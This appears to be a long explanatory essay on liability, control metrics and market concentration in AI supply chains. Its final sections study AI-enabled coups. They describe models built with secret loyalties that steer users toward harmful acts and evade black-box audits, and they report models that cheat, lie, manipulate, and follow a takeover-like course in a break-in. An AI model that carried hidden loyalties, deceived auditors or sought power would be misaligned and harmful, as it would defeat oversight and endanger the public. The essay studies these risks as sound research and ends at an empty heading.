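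Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 vendors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $300,000 loss. A premium of $3,000 each, plus administrative costs, covers the ten losses expected each year. But if all the vendors use the same model and a faulty update makes them all fail in one week, the losses come to $300 million, or 100 years of premiums. Insurers may respond by excluding such events or by requiring vendors to use different models.

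### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a major aim of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A simple version of this idea places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party will take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss.

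Suppose that, before launch, a field in the claims system has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000. The vendor can find the problem with a $5,000 test on real hospital files, while the insurer would have to spend $30,000 on its own test. Asking the insurer to define a field would cost the hospital $500.

Nobody knew beforehand which field would cause trouble, so the hospital would have had to ask about all of them. If the system has 300 fields, that costs $150,000, which is more than the expected loss. Given what was known beforehand, the vendor could therefore have prevented the loss most cheaply. A court could choose the wrong party if it considers only that, in hindsight, the hospital could have prevented the loss for even less by asking one question.

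Even if the vendor is liable, it may not run the test. A vendor that owns only $40,000 can lose no more than that, whatever the court orders. A 10% chance of losing $40,000 costs it $4,000 on average, which is less than the $5,000 price of the test. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the premium depends on whether the vendor tests its software. Making the insurer liable can also work, since a company that expects to lose $100,000 would pay the vendor $5,000 to run the test.

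Some precautions also need more than one party. The vendor cannot test on real hospital files unless a hospital provides them, and a hospital that is sure of full compensation has less reason to do so. Making the vendor solely liable could therefore prevent less harm than splitting the loss between them. This is one reason the Directive lets courts reduce compensation when an injured person was also at fault.

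The company that can prevent harm at the lowest cost also differs from one harm to the next. The vendor is best able to find a faulty rule in its own software, while the insurer is best able to decide who should have access to its payment system. The principle is therefore a better guide for assigning particular duties in advance than for choosing one company to pay for everything. It also doesn't account for who caused the harm or who can afford to pay for it. Reed and colleagues' approach considers a company's contribution as well as its ability to prevent harm, but regulators would have to decide what to do when one company contributed more and another was better able to prevent the harm.

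### How contracts move losses to weaker parties

Companies can move much of the loss among themselves by contract, whatever rule a court applies. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from another, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. Both can be reasonable, for instance when a supplier charges little and cannot know how customers will use its product. They become a problem when a company accepts a risk it can neither control nor afford because it has no other supplier or customer.

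Suppose the vendor is solvent after all, but its contract with the insurer caps its liability at the annual fee of $60,000. The insurer pays the hospital $1 million and recovers $200,000 from the consultancy but only $60,000 of the vendor's $300,000 share, so it bears $740,000 instead of $500,000. The cap also means the vendor has much less to lose from a faulty rule.

A large insurer might instead make a small vendor promise to cover all the insurer's losses. If the vendor has $40,000 in assets, the promise is worth at most $40,000, and enforcing it could bankrupt the vendor. A model developer may also refuse to negotiate its liability cap while a large customer insists on an indemnity, leaving the small vendor with the risk from both.

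*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traces such outcomes to differences in power. A handful of companies control much of the computing capacity and the most advanced models. Software built around the quirks of one model is costly to move to another, so threatening to leave gives a customer little bargaining power. The paper distinguishes between stopping harm, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it. A contract that gives the insurer $60,000 provides some compensation but gives nobody the access needed to correct the software. The paper analyzes roles and simplified markets rather than surveying actual contracts, so it explains how losses can shift to weaker companies but doesn't establish how often they do.

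The Directive forbids contract terms that reduce a company's liability to an injured person, but companies can still divide the cost of compensation among themselves afterwards. It also allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to recover compensation from that company. This can keep a small supplier in business, but it also reduces the supplier's financial incentive to be careful.

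### Faster payment and weaker care

Designating one payer gets the hospital compensated faster because it does not have to find out which company caused the loss. The insurer pays once the hospital files a claim and proves the loss and its connection to the system. A single policy can cover the whole system, so the companies do not each have to insure against the same accident. These advantages are greatest when investigations take years or each company holds only part of the log.

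However, this gives the other companies less reason to be careful. If only the insurer can be liable, the vendor saves $5,000 by skipping its test and risks only its reputation and future business. The insurer can require the test in its contract, but this works poorly if replacing the vendor would take a year. A regulator can require the test by law if it knows which test matters.

Another solution is to let the designated party recover money from the others after it has paid the victim. The insurer would pay the hospital $1 million at once, then seek $200,000 from the consultancy and $300,000 from the vendor. The companies may argue about their shares for years, but the hospital does not have to wait. This keeps most of the speed and some of the incentive, although the insurer still bears the share of any company that cannot pay.

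A party designated to pay for harm will also want power over the systems that could cause it. If the law made the cloud provider liable because it has the most money, the provider would have good reason to inspect its customers' agents, restrict what they do and shut down any that looked risky. Victims would have a solvent company to claim from, but every company on that cloud would depend more on the provider's judgement.

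## Control and how to measure its concentration

Control is the practical ability to cause, change or stop what a system does, with or without permission. For example, a cloud provider that can switch off its customers' agents has control over them, whether or not a law or contract entitles it to switch them off.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that people who warn about losing control of AI often do not define control. They compared definitions from other fields. In military usage, control is a commander's authority over the activities of other units. In management, it is the process managers use to make sure staff carry out a strategy. In cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, it is the use of feedback to steer a system towards a goal. The paper's own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve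 them. This excludes winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably, and the sunrise, which happens anyway.

Their definition concerns whether people get what they want, even if they command no machine. Preventing the misuse of a shared system requires the narrower idea of control over that system, but two of Chin and colleagues' observations apply to both. First, control is specific to a party and a level. In the insurance example, the insurer sets its claims agent's spending limit, the software vendor decides how the agent reads a date, and the cloud provider decides whether the agent runs at all. Second, control requires information, because whoever holds it has to detect what is happening before they can decide what to do and intervene. On the Saturday of the 400 refusals, the insurer could have suspended its agent but had no sign that anything was wrong.

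The table shows how control can come apart from four things that often accompany it.

| Concept | Meaning | A case where it differs from control |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to act, under a system's rules or the law | A thief with a stolen login can pay claims without permission |
| Ownership | Legal rights over an asset | The insurer's shareholders own the company but cannot change how its agent reads a date |
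| Market share | A supplier's portion of sales or use | A vendor with 2% of the market can halt an insurer that would need a year to replace it |
| Influence | The ability to affect what others decide | A hospital association can urge the insurer to change a rule, but the insurer can refuse |

### The power to cause and the power to block

A party can cause an outcome if it can bring it about without anyone's help. It can block an outcome if nobody can bring it about without that party. Paying a claim requires the insurer's agent to approve it and the payment firm's agent to transfer the money. Either company can therefore block a payment, but neither can make one alone. The cloud provider can also block payments by switching off the machines, although it cannot approve a claim.

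A party with blocking power can use it to make others act. If the cloud provider threatens to suspend the insurer unless the insurer buys another product, the insurer may well buy it. The threat works only if the insurer has no quick alternative.

A chokepoint is a part of the system that others cannot do without and that one or a few parties control. Whoever controls it can block everything that depends on it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the industry's supply chain, uses a standard formula to explain why the price of such an input can be a poor guide to its importance:

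percentage change in a product's cost ≈ input's share of the cost × percentage change in the input's price

Suppose gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up 0.1% of the cost of a $30,000 chip. If its price doubles, the chip costs about $30 more. But if the chipmaker cannot get gallium, it cannot make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

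A supplier's blocking power also depends on how long customers would need to replace it. If they could do so in a day, it has little power, even if it serves all of them, but if they would need five years, it can demand a great deal in the meantime.

### The smallest groups that can bring about an outcome

Permission settings do not reliably show who can do what, because software may offer several ways to reach the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) therefore starts from outcomes. For each outcome on a list, it finds every minimal sufficient coalition, which is a group that can bring about the outcome but would lose that ability if any member left. The members, called principals, can be people or AI agents.

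Their introductory example is a bank that wants to compensate a client.

| Design | Minimal sufficient coalition |
|---|---|
| The case handler has no access to payments | None |
| The case handler can pay directly | Case handler |
| The case handler requests a payment and a reviewer approves it | Case handler and reviewer |

The framework calculates three numbers from these groups:

system authority = outcomes that at least one group can bring about ÷ all outcomes on the list

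authority separation = average size of the smallest group, over the outcomes that some group can bring about

principal authority = average of 1/d, over all outcomes on the list

Here d is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes the participant. If no such group exists for an outcome, the participant scores zero for that outcome.

When the case handler gains direct access to payments, system authority rises from 0 to 1. When the bank adds the reviewer, system authority stays at 1 and authority separation rises from 1 to 2. The case handler's principal authority falls from 1 to 1/2, and the reviewer also has 1/2.

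Chen and colleagues applied the framework to three agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes in 46 categories, such as deleting a file, changing who has access to an account, and deploying an application. Each agent has several modes, which made 13 configurations. The table shows how many outcomes each configuration allows and the smallest number of participants those outcomes require.

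| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
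| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with AI review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with AI review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with AI review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible, but it lets the AI assistant act without a second participant. In Ask mode, 279 outcomes need both the assistant and the human user, and in Auto mode an AI reviewer takes the user's place. In Full Access, the share of outcomes that the assistant can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%.

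The names of other modes are no more reliable. OpenCode's Plan mode is meant mainly for planning, but it allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and the agent can bring about each of them alone. Gemini's Plan mode does restrict the agent, cutting the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

In Gemini's other modes, AI review adds nearly one participant per outcome on average without making any outcome impossible. But the framework counts even a careless reviewer as a separate participant, and Chen and colleagues note that people approve most of the requests an agent sends them. A separation of 2 may therefore mean one agent and one person who approves every request.

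The results also depend on the list of outcomes, which gives all 599 equal weight. They show which outcomes are possible but don't estimate how often they occur. If the researchers missed a way to bring about an outcome, the true system authority could be higher and the true separation lower. The test also takes the machines, accounts and existing services as given. It doesn't include the company that hosts the model as a participant, although that company could stop the agent altogether.

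### Copied authority and divided authority

When designers add an agent to a system, they copy authority if the new agent can bring about an outcome by itself, and divide it if the outcome now needs both the new agent and the old one. The table follows a single-outcome example by Chen and colleagues.

| Design | Minimal groups | Principal authority | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A acts alone | A | A: 1 | 1 |
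| Agent B can act instead of A | A; B | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer R must approve what A does | A and R | A: 1/2, R: 1/2 | 2 |

Codex can start further assistants to share its work. They inherit the main assistant's permissions, so in Ask mode each has the same principal authority as the main one, 0.764. This is the fraction of 599 outcomes that an assistant controls, counting the 318 it can bring about alone in full and the 279 it shares with the user as half each. If ten assistants are running, each can bring about the 318 outcomes without the others' agreement.

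A helper agent can have as much control as the main agent, even if its job title suggests a narrow role. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant for looking through code, has a control score of 0.896, the same as the main agent's. Gemini's Investigator scores only 0.115 because it can do little besides read files. Gemini's AI reviewer, by contrast, reduces the main assistant's control. In Yolo mode, it lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and scores 0.450 itself.

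A reviewer can also have authority of its own. The AI reviewer in Codex's Auto mode can bring about 134 of the outcomes without the assistant, mostly by reading protected information, so its score of 0.457 includes some power to act as well as the power to approve.

Suppose each of ten copied agents has an independent 1% chance of deleting the wrong file. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If instead a single agent needs a reviewer's approval, and the reviewer independently misses 1% of its mistakes, the chance falls to 0.01%. But a reviewer that runs on the same model may be prone to the same errors as the agent. If it misses half of the agent's mistakes, the chance is 0.5%, 50 times as high as with an independent reviewer.

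Copying authority is sometimes the right choice, because if an agent handling claims crashes, another can take over without waiting for anyone. But a manager who wants to halt the work can no longer do so by stopping one agent.

### Market shares and voting power

In many organisations, participants hold different numbers of votes. Suppose the four parties that run a shared claims system hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half.

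Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or Herfindahl index for short, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

The index reaches 10,000 when one party holds everything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of parties with equal shares that would produce the same value, which is 3.3 here. US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

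The Herfindahl index ignores the voting rule. In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), John Banzhaf proposed counting how often each party's vote changes the outcome. His method is to list every group that has a majority and mark each member whose departure would leave it without one. The parties here are A, B, C and D, from largest to smallest.

| Group | Combined share | Members it cannot lose |
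|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | A, B |
| A, C | 60% | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90% | A |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70% | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60% | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | None |

The last column has 12 entries. A appears five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their shares of Banzhaf power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power, because each of them can form a majority with A and neither can form one with D alone.

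Now suppose A holds 50.1%. Every group that includes A has a majority and no other group does, so A has all the power. The Herfindahl index can miss this. If 499 other parties hold 0.1% each, the index is about 2,515, down from 3,000 in the original example, which indicates less concentration even though A now decides everything. The same arithmetic applies to shareholders, including founders who keep a majority of votes through special shares, and to holders of voting tokens.

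The voting rule matters as much as the shares. If the original four parties require more than two-thirds of the votes to pass a decision, A can block any decision because the others together hold only 60%, but it still cannot pass one alone. A's Banzhaf power rises from 5/12 to 1/2, but the index does not show how much of that is power to block.

Banzhaf's method also treats every combination of parties as equally likely, while real parties have allies. If one company owns both B and C, they vote as a bloc of 50%, and nothing can pass without them.

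### What the supply-chain map shows

Measuring control in the AI industry is harder because nobody publishes a list of who can block whom. Cen and colleagues' November 2026 map instead uses public reports of deals and partnerships, mostly news and company announcements. A language model extracted pairs of organisations from these reports and classified the tie between them. When the team checked 50 of these ties by hand, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could not be checked.

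The map then shows how unevenly the ties fall among companies.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Equal companies that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. They also have the most partners outside their own cluster of closely linked organisations, so Cen and colleagues consider the network sensitive to a failure at any of them.

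The search method favours this result. It started from 36 model developers, so their ties fill much of the map. It relied on English-language sources and Google's ranking, and could not find secret contracts. It also counts a tie once for each month in which a document reports it. Microsoft and OpenAI have ties in 48 different months, partly because journalists write about them often.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this conclusion, as the top tenth's share of ties and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, have both generally risen since the end of 2023. But the number of equal companies that would give the same concentration index has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both can happen if many companies with only one or two ties join the network, because this widens the gap between the top and the bottom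 even if the largest companies lose some of their share.

A count of ties can also miss a chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it is not among the ten companies that most connect the map's hardware groups. A company with only one customer can still be a chokepoint if everyone else depends on that customer.

### Shares of models, clouds and chips

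Concentration looks different when measured by market share. The table combines Akimitsu's figures with newer ones for cloud services. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports the three largest cloud shares, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* adds smaller providers. The cloud index calculated from these shares is slightly too low because it leaves out the smallest companies.

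| Market | Largest suppliers | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models through OpenRouter, July 2026 | Largest provider 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud services, July to September 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,340 |
| Chip design software | Top three 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 |

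Concentration is low among model developers and cloud providers and much higher in chipmaking. Akimitsu argues that public debate focuses on model developers, where competition is strongest, and that competition law can do little about the chokepoints because they are abroad or under state control.

The figure for models may understate concentration because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, so its customers are people who want to switch. By contrast, nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* used models from three companies. When Akimitsu groups the developers of leading models by country, the concentration index is about 5,500 for the first seven months of 2026, compared with roughly 500 when each developer counts separately, because nearly all of these models come from the United States and China.

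Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's chips at about 60% of the supply of AI computing power. That share alone adds about 3,600 points to the Herfindahl index. Akimitsu cites an older estimate of 86% for the largest supplier of AI chips. The two figures may differ partly because of how Google was counted, since it makes chips largely for its own use.

Nvidia's share may fall further. According to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026), a J.P. Morgan analyst added up the computing deals that large AI developers have announced for 2026 and later. Nvidia's chips made up 28% of the planned capacity, followed by chips developed with Broadcom at 23% and AMD's at 18%. Capacity here is measured in electrical power, and some of the deals may never go ahead. A developer that moves from Nvidia to AMD may still face another chokepoint, since TSMC does about 90% of the packaging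 that current AI chips require.

Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed.

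Counting market shares separately can also overstate the number of independent parties. Anthropic now has its own 2% share of the cloud market, but Google and Amazon have invested in it and supply it with chips. Investing in a company does not necessarily mean controlling it, but these three may not act independently in a dispute among cloud providers.

### Personal agents and the cost of leaving

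Low concentration today does not guarantee that customers can leave later. Max von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, argues that personal agents will be much harder to leave than chatbots. Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. A chatbot user can put the same question to a rival. A personal agent learns its user's preferences and works through the user's bank, calendar and email, so someone who switches has to teach the new agent those preferences and reconnect every account.

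Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an agent and a rival charges $15. Switching takes ten hours, which the user values at $30 an hour. Switching therefore costs $300 and saves $5 a month, so it takes five years to pay off. This lets the first company raise its price or lower its quality a lot before the user leaves.

Companies can also use one product to promote another. Google has built its Gemini agent into Android and its search engine, Meta offers Muse through Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Office. Von Thun fears that a few agents could end up between most buyers and sellers, and that their owners could then demand high commissions and steer what people buy. Businesses can also become dependent on a supplier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that a company adapts its data, security and staff training to one supplier's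 products, and that products that seem to compete may rely on the same cloud or chips.

von Thun acknowledges that the market for agents is still competitive, and the article gives no figures on how many users have tried to switch and failed. The argument is a forecast based on how search engines and social media developed. It would be weaker if users could easily export an agent's memory and permissions to a rival, which is one reason von Thun wants laws to require this kind of compatibility.

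### Many firms that rely on one model

When many firms build on one model, its developer gains control over all of them. It can change the model's behaviour, raise the price or close accounts, and the firms have to adapt. The same dependence also creates shared failures, even when nobody intends harm.

Suppose ten insurers each have a 1% chance of a faulty week. If they use unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is one in 10²⁰. If they use one model and every fault comes from it, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same either way, 0.1 per week, but a fault in the shared model leaves no working insurer to take over. As *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains, choices that make sense for each firm can leave the whole industry fragile. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk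 to the financial system.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm throughout a field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would. A common worry is that a person the algorithm scores poorly will be rejected everywhere.

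*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that this worry is often mistaken. Suppose two firms hire one person each from three applicants. Exactly one applicant goes without a job, whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. If all rankings are equally likely, each applicant's risk is 1/3 with a shared algorithm (2 of 6 possible rankings) and 1/3 with separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs). A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

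Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that using only one algorithm wastes knowledge, because several different algorithms together contain more information than any one of them. In principle, firms could combine them into a single better algorithm, but it is unclear whether this is feasible.

Their reply about exclusion works best when the number of places is fixed. An insurer has no fixed number of claims to approve, so if every insurer's agent misreads the same date, more valid claims go unpaid. The reply also does not cover cases where the model stops working or has a security flaw, because no firm can then process anything.

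Buying from different developers reduces shared failures less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of larger, more accurate models are highly correlated even when different companies built them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions wrong. If all the questions are equally hard and the errors are independent, both models should fail on about 25 of them. But if 50 questions are easy and 50 are nearly impossible, the models will fail on the same 50 without sharing any special flaw. Either way, the firms that rely on them fail together, so the distinction matters more for explaining shared failures than for preparing for them.

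### Switching and open-weight models

There is evidence that control is not becoming more concentrated in a few companies. Amazon lost three percentage points of the cloud market in the year to September 2026, ChannelNews reports, while CoreWeave, Anthropic and SpaceX have gained noticeable shares. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers probably do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Computer Weekly, in *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*, that businesses increasingly regard support for several models as a requirement. A firm that has already tested its software with a second model can credibly threaten to leave its current provider.

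Open-weight models give customers another way to leave a supplier. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run a copy. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, according to Akimitsu. This is strong evidence that developers who can switch easily will use such models, but weaker evidence that banks and hospitals will, since they may have spent years adapting to one supplier.

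A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model no longer depends on the developer for permission or service, but it still needs chips, either in its own machines or through a cloud provider. Open weights reduce the developer's control but not the risk that all copies fail in the same way. If 500 companies run copies of the same model, the developer cannot switch them off, but any flaw in the model is present in all 500. The developer cannot correct the copies either, so each company has to install the repair itself.

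## How one party could misuse control over AI

A company that controls a chokepoint can use it to raise prices, read its customers' data or shut out a rival. Some researchers think that control over more capable AI could also let a few people overthrow a government. The commercial abuses are possible with today's technology, while the argument that machines could carry out most of a coup still depends partly on forecasts.

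A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a military coup, officers use force or threaten to use it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of a democracy that ended this way.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

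In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion. Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, published the report.

1. Rulers and executives need many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse to help them seize power.
2. AI could replace most of those people.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
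4. A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems.
5. Therefore, a very small group could seize a state, even an established democracy.

The number of people a plot needs matters because any of them can refuse to take part or warn others. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 95%.

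A ruler whose robot soldiers obeyed illegal orders would not need human soldiers to cooperate. Sole access to the strongest AI would be dangerous even if every soldier were human, because a group with far better AI than anyone else could hack military equipment, develop weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre its political opponents. A chief executive whose AI engineers obeyed nobody else could also order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass on that loyalty to their successors, some of which could eventually control weapons.

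The table separates what exists in late 2026 from what the argument forecasts.

| Premise | What exists | What is a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need for cooperation | Every government and large company depends on many people | Nothing |
| 2. Replacement | Agents do some programming and office work | AI and robots can replace nearly all soldiers, officials and engineers |
| 3. Loyalty | Models follow their deployers' instructions within limits, and researchers have built secret loyalties into small models | A secret loyalty in a leading model survives military testing |
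| 4. Sole access | Developers use some models internally without releasing them | One group gains a decisive lead and keeps it |

*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development.

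In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a forecaster who posts as nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The forecaster combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, so the figure is one person's judgement.

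### Whether people would still stand in the way

Coup plotters depend on subordinates, but this has often failed to stop them. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and rely on nobody daring to contradict them.

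A small group of soldiers can stage a coup only if most of the army stands aside. Such coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. Replacing soldiers with AI systems could remove that protection. Davidson argues that if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough for a coup.

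Armed forces have good reasons not to buy robots that obey one person, and courts and legislatures could forbid it. But Forethought argues that a war, or the fear of one, could push a government to deploy such systems before anyone has settled whose orders they should follow. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and could use that role to justify demanding obedience. Davidson thinks current US law might permit a robot army that follows the president's instructions. Legal and military resistance is therefore likely to be most effective before deployment, while those who object still have their jobs.

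The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that replacing subordinates with AI would end a ruler's dependence on other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) argues that the ruler would depend on a small group of engineers, whose work is too technical for the ruler to check. Engineers who run a surveillance system could delay its warnings during a revolt without anyone in the palace noticing. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

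Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's flagship data centre. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

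Gunitsky assumes that AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, whereas the coup argument concerns AI that can do the engineers' work too. Even if the engineers remain, a few dozen of them are a weaker check than a whole army and civil service, and they might join the plot. The objection is therefore stronger against rule by one person than against rule by a very small group.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

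If developers trained AI soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders, automation might make coups harder. Forethought's report recommends such training but gives reasons it may not be enough. During a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may lack the information to decide. Some steps towards a coup, such as training a model to favour its maker, may also be legal.

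Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals. The refusals therefore protect the public against ordinary users, and against a president who cannot alter the model, but offer little protection against a chief executive who can order a new version without telling anyone.

A shared AI system might appear to obey the law while actually serving one party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific party's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. When a model's loyalty is open, critics can at least object to it.

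Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a limited secret loyalty. In certain circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions that would benefit one politician. They did this in about 70% of test conversations with those circumstances, and almost never in similar conversations without them.

Auditors who questioned the models from outside could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary models unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even when they knew, the best standard technique exposed the loyalty in only 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out harmful examples even when they made up little of the data, though it made more mistakes as these examples became rarer.

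These models were small by current standards, and the auditors could not examine their internal workings. The experiment suggests that a government should not rely on questioning a model before buying it. It does not show that someone could put a secret loyalty into a leading model without their colleagues noticing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that this would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work. If AI systems did that work, fewer people would see it.

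Auditors can practise on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties.

A model can also favour someone without anyone intending it. In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues describe a publicly deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They report that its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

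### Rival developers and governments

A group cannot have sole access to the strongest AI if its rivals have equally strong systems. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger difference in capability.

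Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If capability on some scale doubles once a year, the leader's system is 19% more capable than theirs, but if it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable. Whether a rival can catch up then depends on how long the rapid growth lasts, which nobody knows. A company could also keep its best models to itself, so that rivals and governments underestimate its lead.

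The leading company's own government is another obstacle, because it can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This is the main reason nonplus gives routes involving only a company leader a combined chance of about 8%. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company instead of restraining it.

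### Losing control to the AI

Someone who tried to seize power with AI might lose that power to the AI, which Christiano (2026) considers a serious danger. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He sees the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence, because OpenAI's models followed almost the same course that an AI takeover attempt would, except that they were not aiming to take over completely and did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome.

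A plotter who took this danger seriously might decide not to try. But a model that hid its aims would not deter anyone, and Forethought's report suggests that a coup using such models could succeed for a while before the models took power themselves. The objection is therefore little comfort to the public, which loses control of the state whether the plotter or the models end up in power.

### Slow concentration without a coup

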